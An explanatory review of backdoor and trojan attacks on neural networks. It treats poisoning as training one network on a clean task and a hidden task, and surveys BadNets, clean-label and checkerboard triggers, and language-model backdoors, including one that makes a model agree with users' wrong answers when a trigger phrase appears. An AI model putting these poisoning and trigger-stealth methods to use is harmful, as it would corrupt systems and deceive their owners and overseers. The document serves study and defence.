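# Backdoor and trojan attacks on neural networks as learning a clean task and a hidden task at once

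## What a backdoored network is

A backdoored neural network does its advertised job, called the clean task, on ordinary inputs. It also does a hidden task, chosen by an attacker, when an input contains a particular feature called the trigger. Some researchers say "trojan" instead of "backdoor" to mean the same thing. The threat is practical because few people train a large network from scratch on data they have inspected. Most download a trained network, pay someone to train one, or gather data from strangers, and any of these can give an attacker a way to add a hidden task.

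### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A traffic-sign classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a probability for each kind of sign, and its answer is the kind with the highest probability. With random weights the answers are worthless. Training improves them by means of labelled examples, which are photographs paired with the name of the sign they show. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output lies from the label, and training looks for the weights that make the total loss small:

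$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of all the network's weights, $F_{\Theta}(x_i)$ is the network's output on photograph $x_i$, $z_i$ is that photograph's label, and $S$ is the number of examples.

Nobody can solve this directly for a network of useful size, so training proceeds in small steps. In their 2015 review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton compare the weights to knobs, which numbered in the hundreds of millions in a typical system at the time. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased very slightly. If the number for some weight is +2, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002, so training lowers that weight a little. Each step changes all the weights at once, each in the direction opposite to the sign of its number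 in the gradient. Training then computes a new gradient and takes another step, usually many thousands of times.

This training procedure doesn't check whether labels are correct, so it updates the weights by the same rule whether a photograph is labeled correctly or not.

The network computes its output in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations, and all the activations an input produces form the network's internal representation of that input. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, found that units in the middle of a network come to represent important features of the task as training adjusts the weights. Nobody has to specify those features. In a sign classifier, one unit might become active on red regions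 and another on eight-sided outlines. If a small yellow square predicts the label in the training data, training can produce a unit for small yellow squares in the same way.

### A stop sign with a sticker

Suppose a company trains a sign classifier on 10,000 photographs, and an attacker has altered 100 of them, all showing stop signs. In each, the attacker has added a small yellow sticker to the sign and changed the label to "speed limit". The same training run lowers the loss on the 9,900 unaltered photographs by making the network good at recognising signs, and on the other 100 by making it classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

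The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target output, the one the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The poison rate is the fraction of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered, which here is 100 in 10,000, or 1%.

Two measurements describe the finished network. Clean accuracy is the fraction of ordinary test inputs that it handles correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the fraction of triggered test inputs on which it gives the target output. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) writes them as averages over two sets of test inputs:

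$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{trig}}}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(F'(\tau(x)) = y^{\text{atk}}(x)\right)\right]$$

$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(F'(x) = y\right)\right]$$

$F'$ is the backdoored network, $\tau(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y^{\text{atk}}(x)$ is the target output, and $y$ is the correct answer. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the equation in brackets holds and zero when it fails. A fair ASR leaves photographs of real speed-limit signs out of the triggered set, because they would count as successes even for a network without a backdoor.

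The figures below are illustrative. They compare the company's network with one trained on the same photographs before the attacker touched them.

| Test (invented figures) | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ordinary photographs, classified correctly (clean accuracy) | 1,940 (97.0%) | 1,934 (96.7%) |
| The 400 stop signs among them, classified as stop signs | 392 (98.0%) | 391 (97.8%) |
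| The same 400 with a sticker added, classified as speed limits (ASR) | 4 (1.0%) | 388 (97.0%) |

Only the last row distinguishes the two networks. The clean network's 4 errors in that row show how often a sticker confuses a classifier that nobody has tampered with.

The same terms apply to language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user's question suggests a wrong answer. Khilar put a trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:", before some training examples and changed their desired answers so that the model agreed with the user's suggestion whether or not it was right. The target output here varies with the question, so the formula uses $y^{\text{atk}}(x)$ instead of a single fixed label.

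### From Geigel's trojan to BadNets

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) credits Geigel (2013) with the first hidden trojan in a neural network. Geigel's proof of concept used a compromised dataset and needed modified code around the network. The weights held a malware payload alongside the intended application's data, and a specific input caused the system to interpret the stored data as the payload.

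The sticker example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST calls this the first backdoor poisoning attack. Papers that cite "Gu et al. 2019" generally mean the journal version, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, which has a new subtitle. The BadNets attack needs no altered software because the misclassification is itself the harm.

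Gu and colleagues imagined a user who sends a network design and a training set to an outside trainer and gets weights back. The user tests the weights on private photographs and accepts them only if the accuracy is high enough. An attacker who could change the design could pass this test by running two networks side by side, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's, with a third component that detects the trigger and chooses which network's answer to output. But the user has fixed the design, so the attacker can't add parts. Gu and colleagues therefore tested whether one ordinary network could do all three jobs with only its weights changed.

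Gu and colleagues first tested their backdoor attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a small network that was 99.5% accurate when trained honestly. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is always dark in the original images. They added triggered copies of training images under false labels and retrained the network. They ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases fell, while the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. It still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. In some runs they had to change training settings, such as the step size, before the training error would settle. An outside trainer can do this, but an attacker who can only add images to a dataset cannot.

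The traffic sign experiment in "BadNets" used 8,612 photographs of US signs in three broad classes (stop, speed limit, warning) and three triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits, 94.2% of those with a picture of a bomb, and 93.7% of those with a flower. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor.

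A variant in which the sticker sent any sign to a random wrong class supplies a useful control. The honest network was still right on 82.0% of stickered signs and the backdoored one on 1.3%, so the sticker's covering part of the sign explains very little of the effect. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

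Part of the backdoor's effect carried over to a new task. After its last layers were retrained on Swedish signs, the backdoored network classified 74.9% of clean photographs correctly, but only 61.6% of triggered ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2% respectively.

### Neighbours of the backdoor

A sticker can also make an unaltered network misread a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier identified it as a Speed Limit 45 sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. An input built to make an unaltered network fail is called an adversarial example. The attacker starts from a finished network and searches for a pattern that pushes its output towards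 the wrong class, so the network's existing weaknesses determine what the stickers look like. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can choose any sticker, and training makes the network respond to it.

Adversarial examples are still a threat in their own right. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, designed patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that sign-recognition systems classify as traffic signs. The patterns worked 97% of the time on the commercial systems of two car brands. Fixing adversarial examples would probably not fix backdoors, because, as Gu and colleagues pointed out, recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is what a neural network is for. Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022),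 add that the two differ in who can exploit them. Anyone may find and use a naturally occurring adversarial example, but the backdoors they construct work only for someone who holds a secret key.

Poisoning, the corruption of training data, does not always plant a backdoor. An attacker who gives random labels to a large share of the sign photographs gets a classifier that is bad at signs in general. NIST calls this availability poisoning. Early targets included spam filters. Attackers filled spam with words from legitimate mail, and filters trained on that spam began to block real messages. Such an attack has no trigger and no second behaviour to switch on. It also tends to be noticeable, because the usual performance figures drop. NIST separately defines targeted poisoning, which changes the answer on a few inputs chosen in advance, without a trigger that would work on new ones.

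A classifier that misreads a sign in fog has a fault that nobody chose and that no fixed addition to the image will reliably reproduce. Other faults that nobody chose can be reproduced this way. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models and found 315 such faults, which they call natural backdoors. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single wrong class. In a model that judges whether a film review is favourable, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the model's verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute such faults mainly to the make-up of the training data.

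A planted backdoor and a natural flaw can look the same in a network's behaviour. The difference is that somebody put the backdoor there and knows the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for training data. Without some assumption about how the data should look, no method can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs in the data naturally. For example, if a town really did use yellow stickers to turn stop signs into temporary speed limit signs, an honest photographer there would produce the same 100 photographs as the attacker, with the same labels.

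### Why a test on clean data misses it

The company in the sticker example has no clean twin, so it sees only its own network's score of 96.7%. Even if it could see the twin's 97.0%, the gap would mean little, because the random choice of 2,000 test photographs moves such a score by about 0.4 percentage points either way. Testing on a million clean photographs would measure clean accuracy very precisely but still leave the ASR unknown, because clean accuracy depends only on what the network does when the trigger is absent. Two networks that classify every clean photograph the same way get the same score, even if they respond differently to a yellow sticker.

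Testing the network with the trigger would expose the backdoor immediately, but the owner would have to guess the trigger. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and fragments of words), and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences.

The owner could still find the backdoor by chance if the trigger appeared in the test data, so attackers choose triggers that are unlikely to appear there. The documentation of TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting trojans, says the most useful trigger is one the attacker controls where the system runs. Failing that, the trigger should occur naturally, but only when the attacker knows what they want the system to do. Krčo and colleagues used a natural trigger, one person's voice. Their altered speech-recognition models transcribe other people normally but replace what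 the target says with a fixed phrase. The attacker doesn't have to alter the recording, so NIST's remark that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data no longer holds for every case.

Clean tests sometimes detect a side effect of the backdoor. In the BadNets sign experiment, average accuracy obscures a drop in the attack's target class. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Krčo and colleagues' backdoor in the speech model Whisper-medium nearly doubled the word error rate on one public benchmark, from 6.69% to 13.24%. An owner who knew the original figure would have seen that something was wrong, but the errors would not have pointed to a backdoor, because the attacker's phrase did not appear in any of that benchmark's transcripts.

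## One network trained on two tasks

The company in the sticker example never asked for a second task. It ran one training procedure on one set of 10,000 photographs. But the average loss over that set is exactly a weighted sum of two averages, one over the 9,900 unaltered photographs and one over the 100 altered ones:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right) = (1-\pi)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\Theta) + \pi\,L_{\text{hidden}}(\Theta)$$

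Here $\pi$ is the poison rate, 0.01 in this case, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on the unaltered photographs, and $L_{\text{hidden}}$ is the average loss on the altered ones. Dividing the total by $S$ doesn't change which weights make it smallest. So the company's ordinary training run looks for the weights that minimise 0.99 times the clean loss plus 0.01 times the hidden loss, whether or not anyone at the company knows that the hidden loss exists. Training one network on a weighted sum of this kind is composite learning. (A "composite attack" is something else, a backdoor whose trigger combines ordinary features, such as an aeroplane in a picture of a car.)

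*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same split in the data distribution. Its poisoned distribution is $(1-\pi)$ times the clean distribution plus $\pi$ times the distribution of triggered examples. Other papers omit the weights. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) describes training on poisoned data as a "dual-task" problem and writes the loss as the clean average plus the hidden average. Taken literally, this loss gives 100 altered photographs the same total weight as 9,900 unaltered ones. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same unweighted sum and extends it to one clean task plus $m$ hidden ones, each with its own trigger. The omission does no harm in experiments because the training code averages over the whole mixed set, which restores the weights.

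At a low poison rate, the clean task gets nearly all of the weight in the training loss. A classifier's loss on one example is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the label, so a probability of 14% gives a loss of about 2. Suppose 1% of 10,000 training photographs are poisoned, and training brings the average loss over all of them down to 0.02. The clean average can then be at most about 0.0202, but the hidden average could still be 2, since 0.01 × 2 is 0.02, and a network with that hidden average would have learned only the clean task. Wang and colleagues' bounds show a similar imbalance. If $\pi$ is the poison rate, a poisoned network's error on clean inputs is at most $1/(1-\pi)$ times its error on the mixture, plus a term for how far the triggered inputs overlap with clean ones. For triggered inputs the factor is $1/\pi$. At a poison rate of 1% the factors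 are 1.01 and 100, so splitting the loss into two tasks doesn't by itself explain why backdoors work at low poison rates.

### A definition with a switch in it

The stickered photographs amount to a second task because their labels follow a different rule. The split in the loss doesn't establish that there are two tasks, since the company could split the loss in the same way between photographs taken on weekdays and those taken at weekends.

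Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, build that into their definition. The main task $m$ assigns labels to ordinary inputs, and the backdoor task $m^*$ assigns labels to inputs that have the trigger. A predicate $Bd$, meaning a yes-or-no test on the input, equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Together the conditions on the backdoored network $F'$ come to this:

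$$F'(x) = \begin{cases} m(x) & \text{if } Bd(x)=0 \\ m^*(x) & \text{if } Bd(x)=1 \end{cases}$$

In the sticker example, $m^*$ is about as simple as a task can be, since its answer is always "speed limit". The definition also allows the attacker's label to depend on the input and its correct label.

Engineers often train one network for several tasks, which is called multi-task learning. The usual design has a shared body and a separate output layer for each task. A network for street photographs might identify the sign through one output layer and the weather through another. Each training photograph has both labels, and the network always gives both answers. A backdoored network has a single output layer, so it gives one answer, which follows the hidden task when the trigger is present and the clean task otherwise. The hidden task's labels must also come from the clean task's set of labels.

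A photograph of a stop sign with a sticker therefore has two candidate labels, "stop" under the clean task and "speed limit" under the hidden one, and the network can output only one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the tasks conflicting for this reason. If no ordinary photograph contains the sticker, though, a single function can still match $m$ on every test input and $m^*$ on every input the attacker submits. The remaining difficulty is fitting both rules into the same weights.

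### When the two tasks interfere

In one simple case they don't interfere in the least. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. Training minimises $\tfrac12\|f\|^2$, which keeps the weight vector $f$ short, plus a constant $C$ times the sum of $\max(0, 1 - y\,f\cdot x)$ over the examples. Suppose there is a direction $u$ (a vector of length one) that clean data never use, so that $u \cdot x = 0$ for every clean input. The attacker adds one example, $r$ times $u$, with the label +1. Now write the weights as $f = b + a\,u$, where $b$ is at right angles to $u$. The training loss becomes

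$$\left[\tfrac12\|b\|^2 + C\sum_{\text{clean}}\max(0,\,1-y\,b\cdot x)\right] + \left[\tfrac12 a^2 + C\max(0,\,1-ar)\right]$$

Only $b$ appears in the left bracket and only $a$ in the right one, so training solves two separate problems. On clean inputs, the poisoned classifier behaves exactly as if it had been trained without the extra example. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a column of zeros to clean data and using it as the attack direction. On 100 test samples, the clean and poisoned models' predictions were identical to two decimal places. The corner pixel in Gu and colleagues' digit experiment is also an unused direction, because it is always dark in the original images. But their network had several layers, and both tasks pass through the same later weights, so the separation need not be exact.

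A backdoor attack works less well when the clean data vary along the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues simulated two clusters of points, one per class, with a trigger that shifts a point by a fixed amount. The poisoned model made the fewest errors on triggered points when the shift was perpendicular to the line between the clusters. The clean points also varied least in that perpendicular direction. A shift along the line between the clusters can carry points from one class into the region of the other, where clean examples with different labels surround them.

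The two tasks can also interfere through their gradients. Suppose a toy network has two parameters, and the gradient is (−2, 1) for the clean loss and (1, 0) for the hidden loss. Increasing the first parameter then lowers the clean loss but raises the hidden loss. With equal weighting, the combined gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), and a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.01 lowers the clean loss by about 0.015 and raises the hidden loss by about 0.005. With weights of 0.3 on the clean loss and 0.7 on the hidden loss, the combined gradient is (0.1, 0.3), and a step with the same learning rate lowers both losses by about 0.001. The gradients change over thousands of training steps, so the weighting that helps both tasks changes too.

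An attacker who runs the training can try several weightings and keep the best. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied one who can't. Their attacker has tampered with the code that computes the loss, but never sees the data, the training run or the finished network. A weighting chosen in advance might leave one of the tasks unlearned. They turned to an existing method, multi-objective gradient descent, which recomputes the weighting during training by solving

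$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\ \left\|\alpha\,\nabla \ell_m + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla \ell_{m^*}\right\|^2$$

where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_{m^*}$ are the losses on the two tasks. The solution is the shortest vector that any mixture of the two gradients can produce. If that vector isn't zero, a small enough step against it lowers both losses. If it is zero, the gradients cancel and no small step can improve both tasks. For the toy network the solution is the 0.3 and 0.7 above.

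The measured benefit of adaptive loss weights is smaller than the argument might suggest. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to read two-digit numbers, with one trigger that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them. With the three losses fixed at equal weights, accuracy was 94.5% on reading, 93.1% on adding and 94.0% on multiplying. Adaptive weights raised these to 96.0%, 95.2% and 95.5%. They report a gain in reading accuracy of 3% or more, but these figures show about 1.6 percentage points. Fixed weights can therefore lower accuracy when the hidden tasks are complicated, but here the network still exceeded 93% on all three tasks.

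### What counts as a backdoor

Much of the literature defines a backdoor by its effect. The attacker has a trigger function $A$, which turns an input $x$ into a triggered one, and the backdoored network gives the target output $t$ on $A(x)$ even though the right answer for $x$ is something else. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* that this definition is much too broad. If $A$ replaces a photograph of a stop sign with a photograph of a real speed limit sign, every competent classifier will answer "speed limit" and so have a backdoor under this definition.

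Their repair brings in a benign network, $f_P$, and adds a condition on the triggered input:

$$f_b(A(x)) = t, \quad \text{where } f_P(x) \neq t \text{ and } f_P(A(x)) \neq t$$

The benign network must not give the target output either before or after the trigger is added. The swapped photograph fails the condition for after the trigger is added. The backdoor region is the set of inputs that meet all the conditions. The backdoored network should agree with the benign one on the triggered version of any other input. In the sticker example, the benign network classified 4 of the 400 stickered stop signs as speed limits, so those four photographs lie outside the backdoor region regardless of how the backdoored network classifies them.

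Tang and colleagues treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs. Their primary task, the clean task, is the distribution that the benign network learns. Their "backdoor task" is wider than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's because it covers everything the attacker wants from the network. It is therefore proportional to the primary task except on triggered inputs, where the attacker's outputs replace the usual ones. A parameter $\beta$ sets how common the triggered inputs are and corresponds to a poison rate of $\beta/(1+\beta)$, so a $\beta$ of 1/99 gives a rate of 1%. Defining both tasks as distributions lets Tang and colleagues measure the distance between them, which affects how easy the backdoor is to detect.

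The repair leaves unclear what $f_P$ stands for. Tang and colleagues describe it as a benign model that outputs the correct label, but real networks don't always do that. Tao and colleagues' patch, for example, made an unpoisoned network assign 93.82% of images to a single class. If $f_P$ is that network, then $f_P(A(x))$ already equals $t$ for nearly every image, so those images fall outside the backdoor region and there is no backdoor. If $f_P$ stands for the correct labels, the same network meets every condition and counts as backdoored. The repair excludes the swapped photograph on either reading, but it separates planted backdoors from natural ones only when $f_P$ is an actual network that nobody has tampered with.

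Tao and colleagues prefer to count both. Their definition requires that the network work well on ordinary inputs, that one fixed transformation make it classify most inputs of a class as the target, and that a person would classify the transformed input as before. The last condition also excludes the swap, since a person would notice that the stop sign was gone. No formula can replace a person's judgement, so in practice they limit how much the trigger changes the input, such as the number of pixels it covers. The definition suits an owner who wants to know whether a network is exploitable. It cannot be used to tell how many tasks the network learned, because all 56 normally trained models they examined had at least one backdoor in this sense.

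### Triggers in ordinary inputs

The two tasks are easiest to separate when the trigger never appears in ordinary data. Suppose instead that 20 of the company's unaltered photographs show stop signs that happen to have yellow stickers, correctly labelled "stop". If the network can't tell these from the attacker's 100, which are labelled "speed limit", it minimizes its loss by giving "speed limit" a probability of 100/120, or 83%, for all 120. The backdoor then works, but the network misclassifies the 20 unaltered photographs. With 300 such photographs instead of 20, the probability falls to 25% and the backdoor fails. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore require that inputs that naturally contain the trigger be a small part of the ordinary data.

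In one example, a classifier of film reviews had the hidden task of giving a positive label to any review that mentions Ed Wood, a director with a reputation as the worst of all time. Accuracy on the main task fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%, because few test reviews name him, while accuracy on the hidden task rose from 53% to 98%. Some of the reviews it mislabelled were real ones that used his name as an insult. For images, *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) also reports only a small loss of clean accuracy when the triggers are things that already occur in the pictures. In these cases the two tasks share inputs as well as weights, and clean accuracy stays high only because the shared inputs are rare.

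### Hidden tasks of another kind

The hidden tasks below require more than always giving the same label, which is barely a task. All but the last come from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who measured performance on the hidden task for both the original and backdoored networks.

| Clean task | Hidden task | Clean accuracy, without and with the backdoor | Success on the hidden task, without and with the backdoor |
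|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 69.1% | 0%, 99% |
| Read a two-digit number | Add its digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 10%, 95% |
| Read a two-digit number | Multiply its digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
| Count the faces in a photograph | Identify four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Classify small images into 100 classes | Reproduce 5,000 training images | 71.4%, 62.2% | Similarity to the originals of 0.915 out of 1 (with the backdoor) |

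In the face experiment, changing a single pixel switched the network from counting faces to identifying people. The network had five outputs, for one to four faces and for five or more. The hidden task reused them for each of four people and "none of them", so the result still looked like an ordinary count. Accuracy on the hidden task was 62%, well below the near-perfect scores of fixed-label backdoors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this to the difficulty of the task, a network not designed for identification, and very unbalanced data.

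Both of those tasks are still classification. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier could hide a different type of task by training image classifiers to reproduce stored training pictures. Each trigger pattern stands for one small patch of one picture, and the network's 100 class scores, read as brightness values, form a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. The loss is again a weighted sum, the usual classification loss plus 100 times a measure of how far the patch is from the original. This meets Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's requirement that both tasks share one set of outputs, if "outputs" means the raw scores and not the class names.

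The attack lowered accuracy on the clean task from 71.4% to 62.2%. Luzon and colleagues' abstract describes it as maintaining performance, but an owner with a clean network for comparison would notice the drop. A network of a different design stored 100 pictures with no loss on its clean task. Storing more pictures made the copies worse and, in the image classifiers, also reduced clean accuracy, while networks with more weights could store more. Luzon and colleagues conclude that conflicting tasks can coexist if the network has enough weights. This is what one would expect if two tasks share one network, and it is difficult to describe in terms of a sticker that misleads a classifier.

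### When a clean network already responds

Attack success rate (ASR) can overstate how much of the hidden task a network learned from poisoning. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) distinguishes "injected" triggers, fixed patterns that only the poisoned network has learned, from "inherent" triggers, which the attacker fits to a pretrained network before the poisoning. An inherent trigger already has some effect before the poisoning, and ASR includes that effect.

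*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* describes a comparison that can separate the effects of the trigger, the poisoned weights, and the two combined. It tests a clean and a backdoored network on inputs with and without the trigger, and each time subtracts the correct label's score from the target label's. Suppose the clean network's difference is −6 on a plain stop sign and −5 on one with a sticker, while the backdoored network's is −6 and +7 (invented figures). The sticker and the poisoning together raised the difference by 13. The sticker alone accounts for 1 and the new weights alone for 0, so the remaining 12, which appears only when both are present, is the hidden task's contribution. For one of Tao and colleagues' natural backdoors, the clean network would already reach +7 with the trigger present, so training on a second task would not be needed to explain the result. The comparison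 requires a clean version of the same network, which a researcher can train but an owner who suspects a backdoor usually can't.

### One task with a misleading feature

The sticker network can be described more simply as having learned one task, recognising signs, from data in which a yellow sticker happened to predict "speed limit". Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or a spurious correlation, meaning that it goes along with a label in the training data but isn't what the label is about. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that only a few studies have treated backdoors this way, and suggests trying defences designed for other spurious correlations. The description seems clearly right for natural backdoors, since nobody supplied a second rule. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found triggers of this kind in clean models of program code. Removing the words with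 the strongest statistical tie to a label weakened the triggers far more than removing other words.

A backdoor trigger can be described as a misleading feature or as a switch to a separate task with a constant answer. The loss formula is the same under both descriptions, so it can't show which is right. The descriptions differ in how the rest of the input should affect the output. If a sticker on a stop sign is just a misleading feature, it should add a large amount to the score for "speed limit" and leave the other scores roughly unchanged, so that "stop" comes second. If the sticker switches the network to a separate task, there is no particular reason for "stop" to come second.

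When the target label is fixed, the evidence leans towards the network learning a shortcut from the trigger to that label. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) averaged the change that a trigger makes to an image classifier's internal representation in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. When they passed this average change through the final layer, it raised the target label's score a great deal and the others very little. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) added a simple side branch to a classifier. Early in training, the side branch learned the trigger rule more than it learned the clean task, while the original branch often placed poisoned images near their true classes. This shows that the two kinds of learning can be separated, though this network was designed to separate them.

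The adding and multiplying triggers are different. With the adding trigger, the network should output 10 for an image of 73 and 6 for an image of 42. A fixed bonus to one label can't produce both answers, because the trigger changes how the output depends on the digits. The same is true when the hidden task is identifying faces or reproducing pictures. A single misleading feature is enough to describe a hidden task with a constant answer, but the others seem to require a second task in the description.

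The hidden task may reuse some of what the network learns from the clean task. Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, has a harmless backdoor that makes it continue an English text in another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the components active under the trigger overlap substantially with those the model normally uses for the output language. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the signal from a nine-token Latin trigger through the network and found that it stays separate from the model's ordinary computations about language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguishes internal features that recognise the trigger from those that change the behaviour, and finds that some features detect the trigger but are not useful for controlling the result. In these models, at least, the network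 seems to have newly learned to recognise the trigger and carry its signal, but it had already learned to write French from the clean task.

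## How the hidden task gets into the network

The attacker in the sticker example altered photographs that the company later trained on. An attacker can also tamper with the training itself, change a finished network's weights, or build the hidden behaviour into the network's design. The model of one network trained on two tasks fits some of these methods better than others. Its loss formula describes training on wrongly labelled data exactly, but it doesn't describe a backdoor in the design, which involves no hidden loss.

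### Wrong labels

An attacker who poisons data needs to control only the data, while the company still chooses the network, trains it and tests the result. Researchers call the attack dirty-label poisoning when the altered examples carry wrong labels, as the attacker's 100 stop signs do. The best-known trigger used in dirty-label poisoning is Gu and colleagues' yellow square, although their attacker also ran the training.

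*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker with less control, who adds some examples to the training set but knows neither the rest of the data nor the network that will learn from it. The clean task was face recognition, and the hidden task was to label any photograph containing the trigger as one particular person. The triggers included a picture blended faintly over the whole photograph and a pair of glasses, which a person can wear in front of the camera.

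The two-task model applies in much the same way to a blended picture, which changes every pixel slightly, and a patch, which changes a few pixels completely. In both cases the altered examples break the clean rule, so a network that follows that rule everywhere has a high loss on them. The network can lower that loss only by responding to the trigger or by memorising the altered photographs one by one.

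The wrong labels are also the attack's weak point, because anyone who looks at a photograph of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see the mistake.

### Correct labels on altered images

Suppose the attacker puts stickers on 100 photographs of speed limit signs and leaves their labels alone. Someone who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. If the attack works, the network will classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. This is called clean-label poisoning, and it's hard to see at first why it would work.

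The training loss still splits into a clean part and a hidden part, but the hidden part no longer measures performance on the hidden task. $L_{\text{hidden}}$ is the average loss on the 100 altered photographs, and the clean rule already classifies all of them correctly. A network that ignores stickers can therefore make this average as small as the clean one. No training example shows a stop sign with a sticker, so the behaviour the attacker wants has to come from generalisation. The network must learn that a sticker is evidence for "speed limit" and give it enough weight to outweigh the red octagon.

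A network can learn the label of an ordinary speed limit photograph from the sign itself, so it relies less on the sticker. To make the trigger more useful for learning the label, Turner, Tsipras and Madry, in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), changed the images before adding it. The changes made the real content harder for a network to recognise, though a person would still agree with the label. Many later clean-label attacks also depend on preparation of some kind, such as training a substitute for the victim's network.

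Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, did without this preparation. Their attacker works out the trigger before seeing any training images, knowing only that the task involves natural photographs. The attacker then adds the trigger to some images of the target class and has no influence over the network's design or training.

Their reasoning extends the point about directions that clean data don't use. A trigger stands out when it shifts an image a long way compared with how much ordinary images vary in that direction anyway. If $\delta$ is the trigger pattern, $\alpha$ its strength, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of clean images (which records how much each pixel varies and how closely each pair of pixels varies together), Yang and colleagues measure this separation as

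$$\text{Sep} = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

In an invented image of two neighbouring pixels, each pixel has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Brightening both by one unit makes $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ equal to 1.05, while brightening one and darkening the other by one unit makes it 20. Both triggers change each pixel by the same amount, but the second produces a contrast that clean images rarely contain. For a full image, under a simple assumption about how alike neighbouring pixels are, the best brightness pattern is a checkerboard of single pixels.

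The formula covers only how distinctive the trigger is, so experiments are needed to test whether a network learns it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, altering 20 images gave an ASR of 95.72%. The trigger changed no pixel by more than 10 of the 255 brightness levels. On IN-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, altering 520 images gave an ASR above 83% with no loss of clean accuracy.

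Those 520 images are 0.4% of the training set, but a clean-label attacker can use only images of the target class. If the classes are of equal size, IN-100 has about 1,300 images in each, so the attacker had to alter about 40% of the target class. On CIFAR-10, the 20 images were 0.4% of the target class. The IN-100 attack therefore requires a good deal more control over the data than the overall rate suggests.

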